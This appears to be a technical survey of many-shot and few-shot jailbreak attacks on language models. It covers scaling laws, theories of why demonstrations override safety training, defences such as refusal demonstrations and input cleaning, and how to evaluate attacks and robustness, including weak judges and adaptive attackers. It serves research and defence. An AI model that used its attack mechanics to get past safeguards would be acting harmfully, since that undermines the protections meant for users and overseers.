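An attacker who can't access a model's training data may still be able to write in its prompt, and language models learn from the prompt's contents. After a few pairs of English words and their French translations, a model will usually translate the next English word without being told to. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) defines this ability, in-context learning, as learning from the information in the prompt alone, without later fine-tuning. The model's weights don't change, so the effect disappears when the prompt is removed.

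*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the prompt as k input-answer pairs followed by a new input for the model to answer. Each pair is one shot, and together the pairs correspond to the support set in few-shot classification. If a prompt contains four film reviews, each with the wrong label, the model may follow the pattern and label a fifth, enthusiastic review negative, although it would label that review correctly without the examples. Similarly, if the pairs show an assistant answering requests that it should refuse, the model may answer the next such request too.

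Wei and colleagues tested demonstrations on about 500 harmful requests. The 2023 version of GPT-4 answered none of them without demonstrations, 1% after five, 46% after ten and 81% after twenty. Demonstrations also work on newer models, though the success rate rises less abruptly. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) report that the success rate of text demonstrations against GPT-5.4 rose from 11% with none to 29% with four and 47% with twelve, and against Gemini 3.5 from 19% to 51%. They also perturbed the demonstrations adversarially, so these rates do not isolate the effect of the examples.

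### The power law

A success rate is a blunt measure when success is rare, because 1% and 0.01% both look like zero in a test with 50 requests. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), therefore also recorded the probability p that a model gave to a particular unwanted answer. They report its negative log-likelihood, −ln p, which is 0 when the model is certain to give the answer, 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is 1%. After n shots, its average over many requests was close to

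C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, the exponent α sets how fast the value falls, and the value cannot fall below K, however many shots are used. When K is zero, the curve is a power law, which appears as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes.

The next table shows the effect of each doubling, using invented values of C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. Real exponents vary with the model and the task.

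| Shots | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 5.66 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| 8 | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 16 | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| 32 | 1.41 | 24.3% |
| 64 | 1.00 | 36.8% |
| 128 | 0.71 | 49.3% |
| 256 | 0.50 | 60.7% |

Every doubling of the number of shots multiplies the negative log-likelihood by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. Going from one shot to two makes the answer ten times as likely, but going from 128 to 256 makes it only 1.2 times as likely. The example fits one-word answers best. For a long answer, the negative log-likelihood adds up over all the tokens, so any exact text remains very unlikely even when the model is sure to comply in some form.

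Few-shot and many-shot attacks therefore lie on one curve, with no threshold at which the attack starts to work. Anil and colleagues found that five shots did not work at all on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. A smooth law can produce this pattern. In the invented example, eight shots produce more than two thirds of the reduction in negative log-likelihood that 256 shots do, but nearly all of the visible rise in probability comes after that. A developer who sees no harmful answers in tests with five demonstrations has learned little about what 200 would do. The slope measured at small n gives a forecast, but the forecast can be wrong because K has little visible effect at small n. With K = 1 in the example, the probability would never pass 37%.

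Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer shots. Both findings suggest that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning. A defense that suppressed this learning would also make the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

The formula also gives a way to judge safety training. Ordinary training, and training on the attack itself with up to ten shots, raised C but left α roughly unchanged. If training doubled C to 16 in the example, an attacker would need four times as many shots to get the same result, and the probability of a harmful answer at 256 shots would still be 37%. If training instead cut α to 0.1 and left C at 8, that probability would be 1%. Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning only delayed the harmful answers.

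### Demonstrations as evidence

Why should a handful of examples outweigh months of safety training? Wei and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a safe and a harmful way of answering, and Zhang, Mistry and colleagues develop the idea. Safety training makes the harmful mode unlikely but doesn't remove it, and each demonstration is evidence about which mode is at work. If λ is the prior probability of the harmful mode and each harmful demonstration adds the same evidence a, then after k of them

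log-odds of the harmful mode = ln(λ / (1 − λ)) + k · a

Suppose the harmful mode starts with a probability λ of 1%, which is a log-odds of −4.6, and each harmful demonstration adds a = 0.5 to the log-odds. The probability of the harmful mode then rises to 7% after four demonstrations, 60% after ten and more than 99% after twenty. Demonstrations of refusal lower the log-odds.

This formula and the power law can't both be exact. If each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, −ln p shrinks exponentially once the harmful mode is likely, much faster than under a power law. The measured rates don't fit constant evidence well either. Converted to log-odds, the GPT-5.4 results rise by 1.2 over the first four demonstrations but by only 0.8 over the next eight. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues allow for demonstrations that overlap and for a harmful mode that sometimes still refuses, and either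 could explain the slowdown. But with those allowances, the account predicts little more than that extra demonstrations help the attacker.

Their direct evidence for two modes comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. They compressed its internal states under different prompts and fitted mixtures with one to four clusters. Two clusters gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, which supports the claim of two modes but does not show that the model weighs evidence by Bayes' rule.

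### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

Another account holds that reading harmful demonstrations has the same effect as fine-tuning on them, except that it lasts only as long as the prompt. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (May 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues first put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful question and recorded the model's internal state at the last token. They compared the states on a two-dimensional map made beforehand from harmful and harmless requests without demonstrations.

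With one demonstration, the states lay in the region of harmful requests, which the model refuses. With 16, they lay entirely on the harmless side, and the states for intermediate numbers of demonstrations fell between the two in the right order. The pattern appeared in both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This is good evidence that the demonstrations gradually change how the model represents the question. The map has only two axes, so it can't show whether the states moved in the direction that fine-tuning would have moved them.

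The theoretical argument for that has two parts. One comes from *Learning without training* (2025), which shows that the context acts on a simplified transformer block like a small change to the block's weights. Let W be a weight matrix, a the vector that reaches it when the model reads the question alone, and b the vector that reaches it when the demonstrations come first. Define

W′ = W + W(b − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

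Then W′a = Wb, so the changed weights without the demonstrations give the same result as the original weights with them. For example, if W is the identity matrix, a = (2, 0) and b = (2, 1), the formula adds 0.5 to the lower left entry of W, and the new matrix turns (2, 0) into (2, 1).

The result is exact for this simplified block, but it proves less than it seems to, because the same formula works for any b and so for any context, including one that teaches the model nothing. The change also depends on a, and so on the question, while fine-tuning produces a single set of weights that is used for every question. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to more realistic blocks and to every position in the text, but tests it only on simple linear regression tasks and leaves large models for later work.

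In the other part of the argument, Chen and colleagues write the model's state for the question x as Z(x; θ), where θ stands for the weights. They set the state after N demonstrations equal to

Z(x; θ − (η/N) · sum of gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on demonstration i and η is a step size. A first-order expansion, which replaces the curve by its tangent, then gives a shift of about

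−(η/N) · sum of ∇Z · gᵢ

Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations would move the state in this direction. The tangent approximation is accurate only for small steps. For the function θ² at θ = 3, a step of 0.01 changes the true value by 0.0601 and the tangent approximation by 0.06, but a step of 1 changes them by 7 and 6. It is not known whether the shift that moves a question from the refused region to the answered one is small enough for the approximation to be accurate.

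A more serious gap is that the first formula, a definition that precedes the expansion, already assumes that the prompt acts as a gradient step on the demonstrations. The expansion therefore shows only that if the prompt works like a small step of fine-tuning, the state moves as fine-tuning would move it. Chen and colleagues present the expansion as proof and call the prompted and fine-tuned states "structurally isomorphic", but their limitations section describes the theory as an approximation that misses architectural details and decoding effects. A direct test would compare the shift caused by the prompt with the shift from fine-tuning the model on the 16 demonstrations, which the drift measurement doesn't do.

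The formula also fits the data poorly in two ways. It averages the gradients over the N demonstrations, so 16 similar ones should move the state no further than one does, unless the step size grows with N. It is also a sum, so the order of the demonstrations should not matter. But when Chen and colleagues added a refusal to the attacker's examples, its position strongly affected the result. The attack succeeded on Llama 63.5% of the time without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. The fine-tuning account is a useful analogy and led to a defence that performed well in tests, but the defence's success depends on something the first-order argument leaves out.

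### Length as well as content

In most studies, prompts with more shots are also longer, so the results don't separate the effect of the number of shots from the effect of length. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separated them by filling the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. On the Llama and Qwen models tested, the success rate changed with the length of the prompt, and the number of examples affected only the point at which the rate began to dip.

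The rate peaked early, at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and recovered near the longest length the models accept. The topic of the examples made little difference, contrary to what Anil and colleagues had found. Harmless questions with ordinary answers weakened refusals about as much as harmful ones did, and more on the Llama models.

This seems hard to explain under either account, since harmless examples are neither evidence for a harmful mode nor a harmful training set. Kim, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learn a general habit of answering any question. A long run of answered questions contains no refusals, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in a similar way.

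Length is probably not the only cause, however, because the main tests also included an instruction that worked against the model's safeguards. With a harmless instruction, the attacks mostly failed until the context was nearly full. The study counted successes on 50 harmful requests, whereas the power law describes the probability of a given answer, so the two kinds of curve may differ in shape.

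Training also seems to affect this pattern. Before instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, harmful examples made Llama-3.1-8B more vulnerable and harmless ones did not, as expected. After instruction tuning, it was better at resisting harmful examples but worse at resisting harmless ones. If that holds for other models, safety training on examples of the attack could leave models vulnerable to prompts that contain nothing objectionable, and a filter that looks for harmful examples would also miss those prompts.

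### Defences and their cost

Defenders can also use demonstrations, by showing the model refusing. Other defenses are to add warnings, clean up the input or train the model against the attack. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, April 2025) combined input cleaning with training. The table shows how often attacks by demonstration succeeded, as judged mostly by automatic classifiers, which make mistakes.

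| Defence | Model and shots | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two refusals at the start, Wei and colleagues | Vicuna-7B, 10 | 87% | 56% |
| Refusals at the start, Anil and colleagues | Claude 2.0, 205 | 61% | 54% |
| Warning text at both ends, Anil and colleagues | Claude 2.0, 205 | 61% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on attacks, Ackerman and Panickssery | Llama-3.1-8B, 48 | 44% | 2% |
| One refusal after the question, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 or 64 | 63.5% | 4.2% |
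| Safe examples when a detector sees risk, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, 8 | 53% | 24% |

Refusals placed at the start of the prompt work well against a single harmful demonstration. On Vicuna, two refusals cut the attack's success rate from 8% to 1%. They fail against many harmful demonstrations. The mixture model explains why so few refusals are enough when the prompt contains no harmful demonstrations. Wei and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the model close to its harmful mode grows with ln(1/λ), where λ is the harmful mode's initial weight, and the number needed to bring it close to its safe mode grows with ln(1/(1 − λ)). At λ = 1%, these terms are 4.6 and 0.01. The theorem treats each kind of demonstration separately, so it doesn't cover a prompt with two refusals and 200 harmful answers.

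These refusals have little effect on ordinary use. With two of them, Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.68 to 6.59 out of 10, and GPT-4's rose from 8.89 to 9.24. Adding more demonstrations does more harm. When Zhang, Mistry and colleagues always added eight safe demonstrations, the average benchmark score of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 72.1 to 70.4. They therefore use a separate detector to decide when to add them. If the risk looks low, the prompt stays unchanged, and if it looks high, the request is refused outright. The demonstrations are added only in between, which kept the score at 71.5. The remaining 24% success rate is close to the 21% that the same attack reached without any demonstrations, so the defence removes most of the examples' effect but doesn't fix the model's other weaknesses.

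In Ackerman and Panickssery's input cleaning, the company hosting the model deletes the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's from the user's input, so that an invented dialogue looks less like a real one. They also fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations and attacks that end in a proper reply. Cleaning alone stopped almost all harmful answers on three of their four test sets. On the fourth, where the demonstrations taught the model to insult the user, only 27% to 46% of its replies were acceptable, depending on the judge, and fine-tuning raised this to 98% or more.

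Ackerman and Panickssery's results contradict those of Anil and colleagues on the main point, because fine-tuning flattened the slope of the power law rather than only raising its starting level. The downward slope vanished on three test sets but remained on one set of harmful questions, at about half the size that cleaning alone had left. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to training attacks that used imitation markers, without which the defence did not carry over to new cases. Panickssery worked on both studies. Ackerman and Panickssery kept their prompts within 8,192 tokens, and they estimate that on the set where the slope remained, the attack would start to work again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B accepts up to 128,000 tokens, the length that Kim, Lee and colleagues used, so a longer test on the same model could check this estimate.

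The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, learned a new number task from examples just as well, and scored 7.73 on MT-Bench against the original's 7.85, a difference well within chance. In side-by-side comparisons of replies in ordinary conversations, judges preferred the original model, by 53% to 22% in one comparison, apparently because the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery also tried steering the model's internal states directly. The intervention was either too weak to matter or also disrupted ordinary learning from examples, which fits the idea that the attack and ordinary learning share a mechanism.

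Chen and colleagues append a refusal pair that four of them had already used to repair fine-tuned models. In a test with 32 to 256 harmful shots, the attack's success rate stayed at or below 4.2% on all four models. Appending the pair adds about 0.05 seconds to a reply. Llama's average score on seven ordinary benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and its refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. On a second set of harmless requests, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 3.2%.

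Some of the reported gains should be treated with caution. The main results give 63.5% for undefended Llama and 39.5% for undefended Qwen at 32 shots, but a later passage gives the Llama figure at 64 shots and reports that Qwen rose from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. If the later passage is right, the improvement at 32 shots is smaller than the main results suggest. The defence also reduced two multi-turn attacks to exactly 0.0% in all 16 combinations of model and test, some from above 95%. This result should be independently replicated because it is unusually uniform.

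Few of these tests include an attacker who knows the defence. Wei and colleagues ran two white-box attacks that optimized the prompt with the refusals already in place. These averaged 40% and 44% success with two refusals, against 65% and 67% without them. Neither attack used demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery tested attackers who replace the deleted markers with imitations, but not ones who search for prompts that beat the fine-tuned model. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues tested adaptive attacks and concluded that stronger ones remain a challenge. Chen and colleagues left adaptive attackers to future work, so their 4.2% applies to an attacker who doesn't know that a refusal will follow the question.

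## Measuring how well a few-shot attack works

A success rate such as the 4.2% that Chen and colleagues measured applies to one attack, built from particular examples and scored in a particular way. The choice of examples matters more when there are few of them. Four typical photographs may yield a much stronger perturbation than four unusual ones, and a single run can't show how much of the result was due to luck.

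### A test protocol

A sound test keeps the attacker's examples apart from the inputs that measure success:

1. Set aside a test set, and use it only for the final scores.
2. Draw k examples at random from the remaining data. The attacker gets nothing else.
3. Build the attack from these k examples, including every choice of settings.
4. Score the attack on the test set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh draws, and report the average and the spread.
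6. Do the same for other values of k and for the full training data, with the same victim model, perturbation budget and scoring rule.

If researchers skipped step 1 and scored Zhao and colleagues' four-image perturbations on the images used to compute them, the attack would look perfect. Step 3 is easier to break without noticing. Khrulkov and Oseledets, for example, compared layers on their test images. Liu and Lao fitted their noise with a pool of 60 user questions and took their 15 test questions from the same pool, so their results don't show how well the noise works with new questions. An attacker can hold back some of the k examples for choosing settings.

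The full-data result from step 6 and random noise of the same size are the two reference points. If noise fools a classifier on 10% of inputs, the few-shot attack on 40% and the full-data attack on 90%, the few-shot attack has covered (40 − 10)/(90 − 10), or about 38%, of the distance from noise to full data. The comparison is fair only if the few-shot attack gets enough computation, because a fixed number of passes through a smaller set means fewer updates.

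The protocol also applies to other few-shot attacks. Each repeat of a poisoning attack requires retraining the model, and a backdoor test must measure the model's behaviour both with and without the trigger. When the attack uses demonstrations in a prompt, each repeat needs new demonstrations, which must not include any of the test requests.

### How much the draw matters

Suppose a researcher draws four images, computes a universal perturbation and fools the classifier on 400 of 1,000 test inputs. The 95% margin of error is

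1.96 · √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) = 0.030

or about 3 points either way. This is the margin for that one perturbation on another 1,000 inputs. It leaves out what four other images would have produced.

Suppose the researcher makes ten draws, with rates of 22%, 28%, 31%, 35%, 38%, 41%, 44%, 47%, 53% and 61%. The average is again 40%, but the standard deviation is 11.8 points. The choice of test inputs accounts for only about 1.5 points of standard deviation, or 2% of the variance, so nearly all the spread comes from the draws. The 95% margin for the average of ten draws is 8.4 points. Testing on 100,000 inputs would barely narrow this margin, while making 40 draws would cut it to about 4 points.

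A researcher who reported only the best draw would publish 61%. If the rates follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is 18 points here. A real attacker could also try ten perturbations and keep the best, but would need 40 images instead of four and some way of testing the perturbations on the victim.

Comparing two attacks takes fewer draws if both use the same draws. If one attack beats the other by 4 to 6 points on each of the ten draws, it is almost certainly better, even though each attack's average has a margin of error of 8 points.

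The draws also have to be independent. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that research on few-shot classifiers usually lets the same images appear in many test tasks, so the confidence intervals reflect the randomness of the sampling but not of the data, and are too narrow. The same can happen with an attacker's examples. A pool of 20 images contains 4,845 different sets of four, but at most five sets that share no image. Running all 4,845 would give a tiny margin of error for an average that still depends on the same 20 images.

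Training also adds randomness to the results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open language models on two harmless datasets, five times each with different random seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each version answered. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the effect varied with the seed. In the case with the largest gap, the same model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings answered 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

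Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave different scores when its answers were randomly sampled. More random sampling raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher using one seed might have concluded otherwise. A defence that lowers the rate by five points in one fine-tuning run may therefore have had no effect.

### What zero successes can show

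If an attack has a true success rate p, the chance that it fails in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 3% and 100 trials, this is about 5%, so a test with no successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) bases a wider analysis on this bound, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalized in 1983. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a success.

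In a few-shot test, the independent trials are often the draws of the few examples rather than the test inputs. If one perturbation fails on 100 images, its success rate is probably below 3%. But if ten perturbations from ten separate draws all fail, as many as 26% of draws could still produce one that works, because at that rate all ten would fail about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

Kaur also calculates how much a failed attack should change one's beliefs. Let q₁ be the chance that the attack succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. Each failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

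(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a single failure cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. With q₁ = 0.1% and q₀ = 0.05%, 520 failures in a row only multiply the odds by 0.77. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, failures provide no information, however high the rates are. Kaur's calculation assumes that the tester knows both rates, which is rarely true, but it shows why a long run of failures by a weak attack can be weaker evidence than one failure by a strong attack.

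### Three measures on the same images

Suppose a researcher adds the same perturbation to 1,000 images and runs two classifiers on them. The classifiers mislabeled some images before the attack, and they still mislabel all of those images afterward.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 800 | 600 |
| Correct labels that the attack changes | 300 | 200 |
| Wrong labels that the attack changes | 100 | 150 |
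| Fooling rate | 40% | 35% |
| Attack success rate, share of correct answers broken | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| Attack success rate, share of all answers now wrong | 50% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 40% |

Under attack, A labels 500 images correctly and B only 400, so a user would be better off with A, even though B has a lower fooling rate and loses a smaller share of its correct answers. The fooling rate measures how often the perturbation changes a model's predictions, while robust accuracy also counts the mistakes the model would have made without the attack.

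The two versions of the attack success rate count different things. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate as the share of all test inputs that end up with a wrong label within the budget, which equals 100% minus the robust accuracy. The paper also notes that a rate at one budget can mislead, because an attack may do well at one budget and badly at another. A curve of robust accuracy against the budget avoids this, but its height still depends on how accurate the model was before the attack.

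### Comparing attacks that transfer

Comparisons of transfer attacks are fair only if every attack uses the same substitute, victims, images and budget. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 such attacks and compared them, category by category, under shared settings. They used 1,000 images, a max-norm budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and, unless stated otherwise, a ResNet-50 substitute. Some published methods did not beat established ones in these tests, which suggests that the original comparisons were unfair.

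Ten steps of iterative FGSM misled the substitute on 99.6% of images, but seven other ordinary networks on only 7.5% to 36.5%. Single-step FGSM misled the substitute on 49.2%, yet it did better than the iterative version on all seven other networks. An attack's success on the substitute is therefore a poor guide to how well it transfers. The benchmark's averages also include the substitute, which raises the average for iterative FGSM from 21.7% over the other 12 victims to 27.7% over all 13.

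The results also show why the choice of measure matters. Against one adversarially trained victim, most of the gradient-based attacks had success rates between 40% and 44%, although their rates varied widely on other victims. The measure counts every wrong label as a success, so much of that 40% probably comes from images that the victim gets wrong without any attack.

The benchmark uses a standard, fully trained network as its substitute, so its results could serve as a full-data reference for substitutes trained on a few images. However, these results are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who allowed larger changes.

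### Changed answers and intended answers

An attack on a model that writes free text can disturb the answer without producing the one the attacker wants, as Liu and Lao found with their noise. They counted an answer as changed if its text was less than 85% similar to the original, and 66.4% of answers met that test. A language model judged that the meaning had changed substantially in 46.6%. On one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, the noise altered the wording of every answer but substantially changed the content of only 56%.

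Their total also depends on the mix of models. They report that the share of changed answers rose from 50.0% when they used two models to compute the noise to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four. They tested each version on the same models they had used to compute it. The noise never affected BLIP-2, and nearly all of the rise comes from BLIP-2's share of those models falling from a half to a third and then a quarter.

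To check their judge, Liu and Lao compared its verdicts with those of a second AI model. The two agreed well on whether the target phrase had appeared, with a kappa of 0.77 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). People might still disagree with both models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reasons for concern about automatic judges. It compares four of them with human ratings of answers that five attack methods drew from four open language models. On a sample in which people had rated half the answers harmful, the judges on average did only slightly better than guessing. Changing the cut-off between harmful and harmless did not solve the problem. Depending on the attack, one judge's AUROC on Llama's answers ranged from 48% to 64%, where 50% is chance. The judges also sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict, so a majority vote is not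 a reliable fix.

These figures come from a hard sample, because people rated only the answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. The study therefore measures false alarms well but doesn't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

A judge's false alarms matter most for attacks that try many times and count one flagged answer as a success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. An attack that never works but makes 1,000 attempts at each request would have a measured success rate of 63%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest raw rate had made the most attempts, and it dropped to last place after correction for false alarms.

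The correction multiplies the raw rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. A full correction also divides by recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. With a precision of 50% and a recall of 75%, a raw rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate of 40%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends that researchers report their judge's precision and recall, measured on answers that people have labelled.

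A defence can also be too similar to the judge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that a filter built like the judge may score almost perfectly by blocking the answers the judge would flag, while harmful answers that both miss still get through. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that aren't comparable. For example, a rate based on one attempt per request can't be compared directly with one based on the best of 32 attempts, even if two papers call both the attack success rate.

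### Weak attacks that make a defence look strong

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack within the same budget can only lower the measurement. A researcher who tests a defence with a weak attack will therefore overestimate how robust it is.

An attack can be weak simply because it takes too few steps or its steps are too small. If the budget is 8 grey levels and PGD takes ten steps of half a level, no pixel can move by more than 5 levels, so part of the budget goes unused. Adding steps doesn't always help. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levelled off after a few steps. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than 75%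 of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best point found so far.

Hidden gradients are harder to notice. PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct class's score is 2 points higher than the other's, 1 − p is 0.12. Multiplying both scores by 10 doesn't change any decision, but it reduces 1 − p to about 0.000000002, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to 1 and the gradient becomes zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

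Croce and Hein therefore use a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It is

−(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

where z_y is the score of the correct class. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. For scores of 50, 30 and 10 it is also −0.5, so the rescaling no longer hides anything.

Other defences hide gradients through operations that have no useful gradient, random changes to the network or the input, or long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on such effects. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong warning sign of hidden gradients is a black-box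 attack that succeeds where white-box attacks fail, as happened with one of Papernot and colleagues' digit classifiers. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that a popular list of five warning signs doesn't catch every case.

Croce and Hein combined two forms of Auto-PGD with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients, into AutoAttack, a test with no settings to tune. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers reported for all but two of the classifiers. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers. Researchers still use AutoAttack, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

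Even a well-designed attack can fail because of its code. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine networks and compared each attack's robust accuracy at each budget with the best result any attack achieved. An attack that matched the best result at every budget would score 100%. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The researchers attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also describes robust accuracy as particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation.

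Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimal test, since a fixed set of attacks can't account for every new defence. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a stricter test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models. Their success rate exceeded 90% against most of them, although most of the papers introducing the defences had reported rates near zero.

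Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than fixed ones, however. In tests of Google's Gemini 2.0, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks did at least as well as fixed ones in 16 of 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight. Khan and Krawczyk adapted PGD to their anomaly detector by averaging the gradient over ten random shifts of the image. The adapted attack did much more damage than ordinary PGD on one benchmark but slightly less on VisA, where it left the AUROC at 62.5%, compared with 61.8%. A tester should therefore run both kinds and report the worst result for the defence.

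### Realistic attackers and strict tests

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker in a test should know. One argument is that tests should use realistic attackers, who are more likely to have a few examples than a company's weights or training data. *Ares* (2022) argues that the attackers assumed in most research give practitioners little reason to care about adversarial examples, and cites a survey in which most organisations knew of such attacks but lacked the tools to study or prevent them. A few-shot test estimates the risk from an attacker a company may actually face and shows how that risk grows with each extra example.

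The argument for full access comes from computer security, where testers assume that the attacker knows the system's design. Nasr and colleagues take this view and give their attackers a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. A realistic limit can also go out of date when an attacker steals the weights or collects more data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a reason unrelated to security, which is that robustness measures how much a model's decisions differ from people's. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether anyone could carry out the attack.

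Tests have limits even with full access to the model. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small, norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for a robust image classifier. Attacks on language models usually have no such bound, so a tester can't search all the allowed inputs or even define success precisely. Companies also update their models without notice, which can make a test impossible to repeat.

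A successful few-shot attack shows that an outsider with few resources could do harm, while a successful full-access attack shows only that a weakness exists. But a failed few-shot attack is weaker evidence that a model is robust than a failed full-access attack. Suppose a few-shot attack succeeds against 5% of weak models and 2% of robust ones, and a full-access attack succeeds against 90% of weak models and 40% of robust ones. By Kaur's formula, it would take 58 independent failures of the few-shot attack to lower the odds that a model is weak as much as one failure of the full-access attack.

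A few-shot attack may also fail because its algorithm is weak, not because the attacker has too few examples. In tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues with 500 images, the oldest method for universal perturbations did poorly, while their own method fooled every network on most images. A tester who had only the older method could have concluded that 500 images were too few for a dangerous attack.

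## Training on attacks when adversarial examples are scarce

Developers can use attacks to train a model as well as to test it. Adversarial training changes a model's weights by teaching it the correct labels for attacked inputs, whereas the refusals that Chen and colleagues add to a prompt protect only that prompt. Adversarial training usually relies on a large training set and a fresh attack on every input, but some defenders have only a few captured examples of a new attack, or only a few labelled inputs to train on.

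### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss low on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues proposed, looks for weights that

minimize the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ e of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

L is the same loss as before, with the weights written out. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the developer's. One training step goes as follows:

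1. Draw a batch of training inputs with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each input to find a perturbation that raises the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the altered inputs, still using the correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient, and return to step 1.

Because step 2 attacks the current weights, every change to the model brings a new attack.

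With seven PGD steps, adversarial training takes eight gradient computations per batch, seven for the attack and one for the weights, while standard training takes one. It also needs more data, since its effect depends heavily on how much is available, according to Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation*. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) states that robust models also need larger networks.

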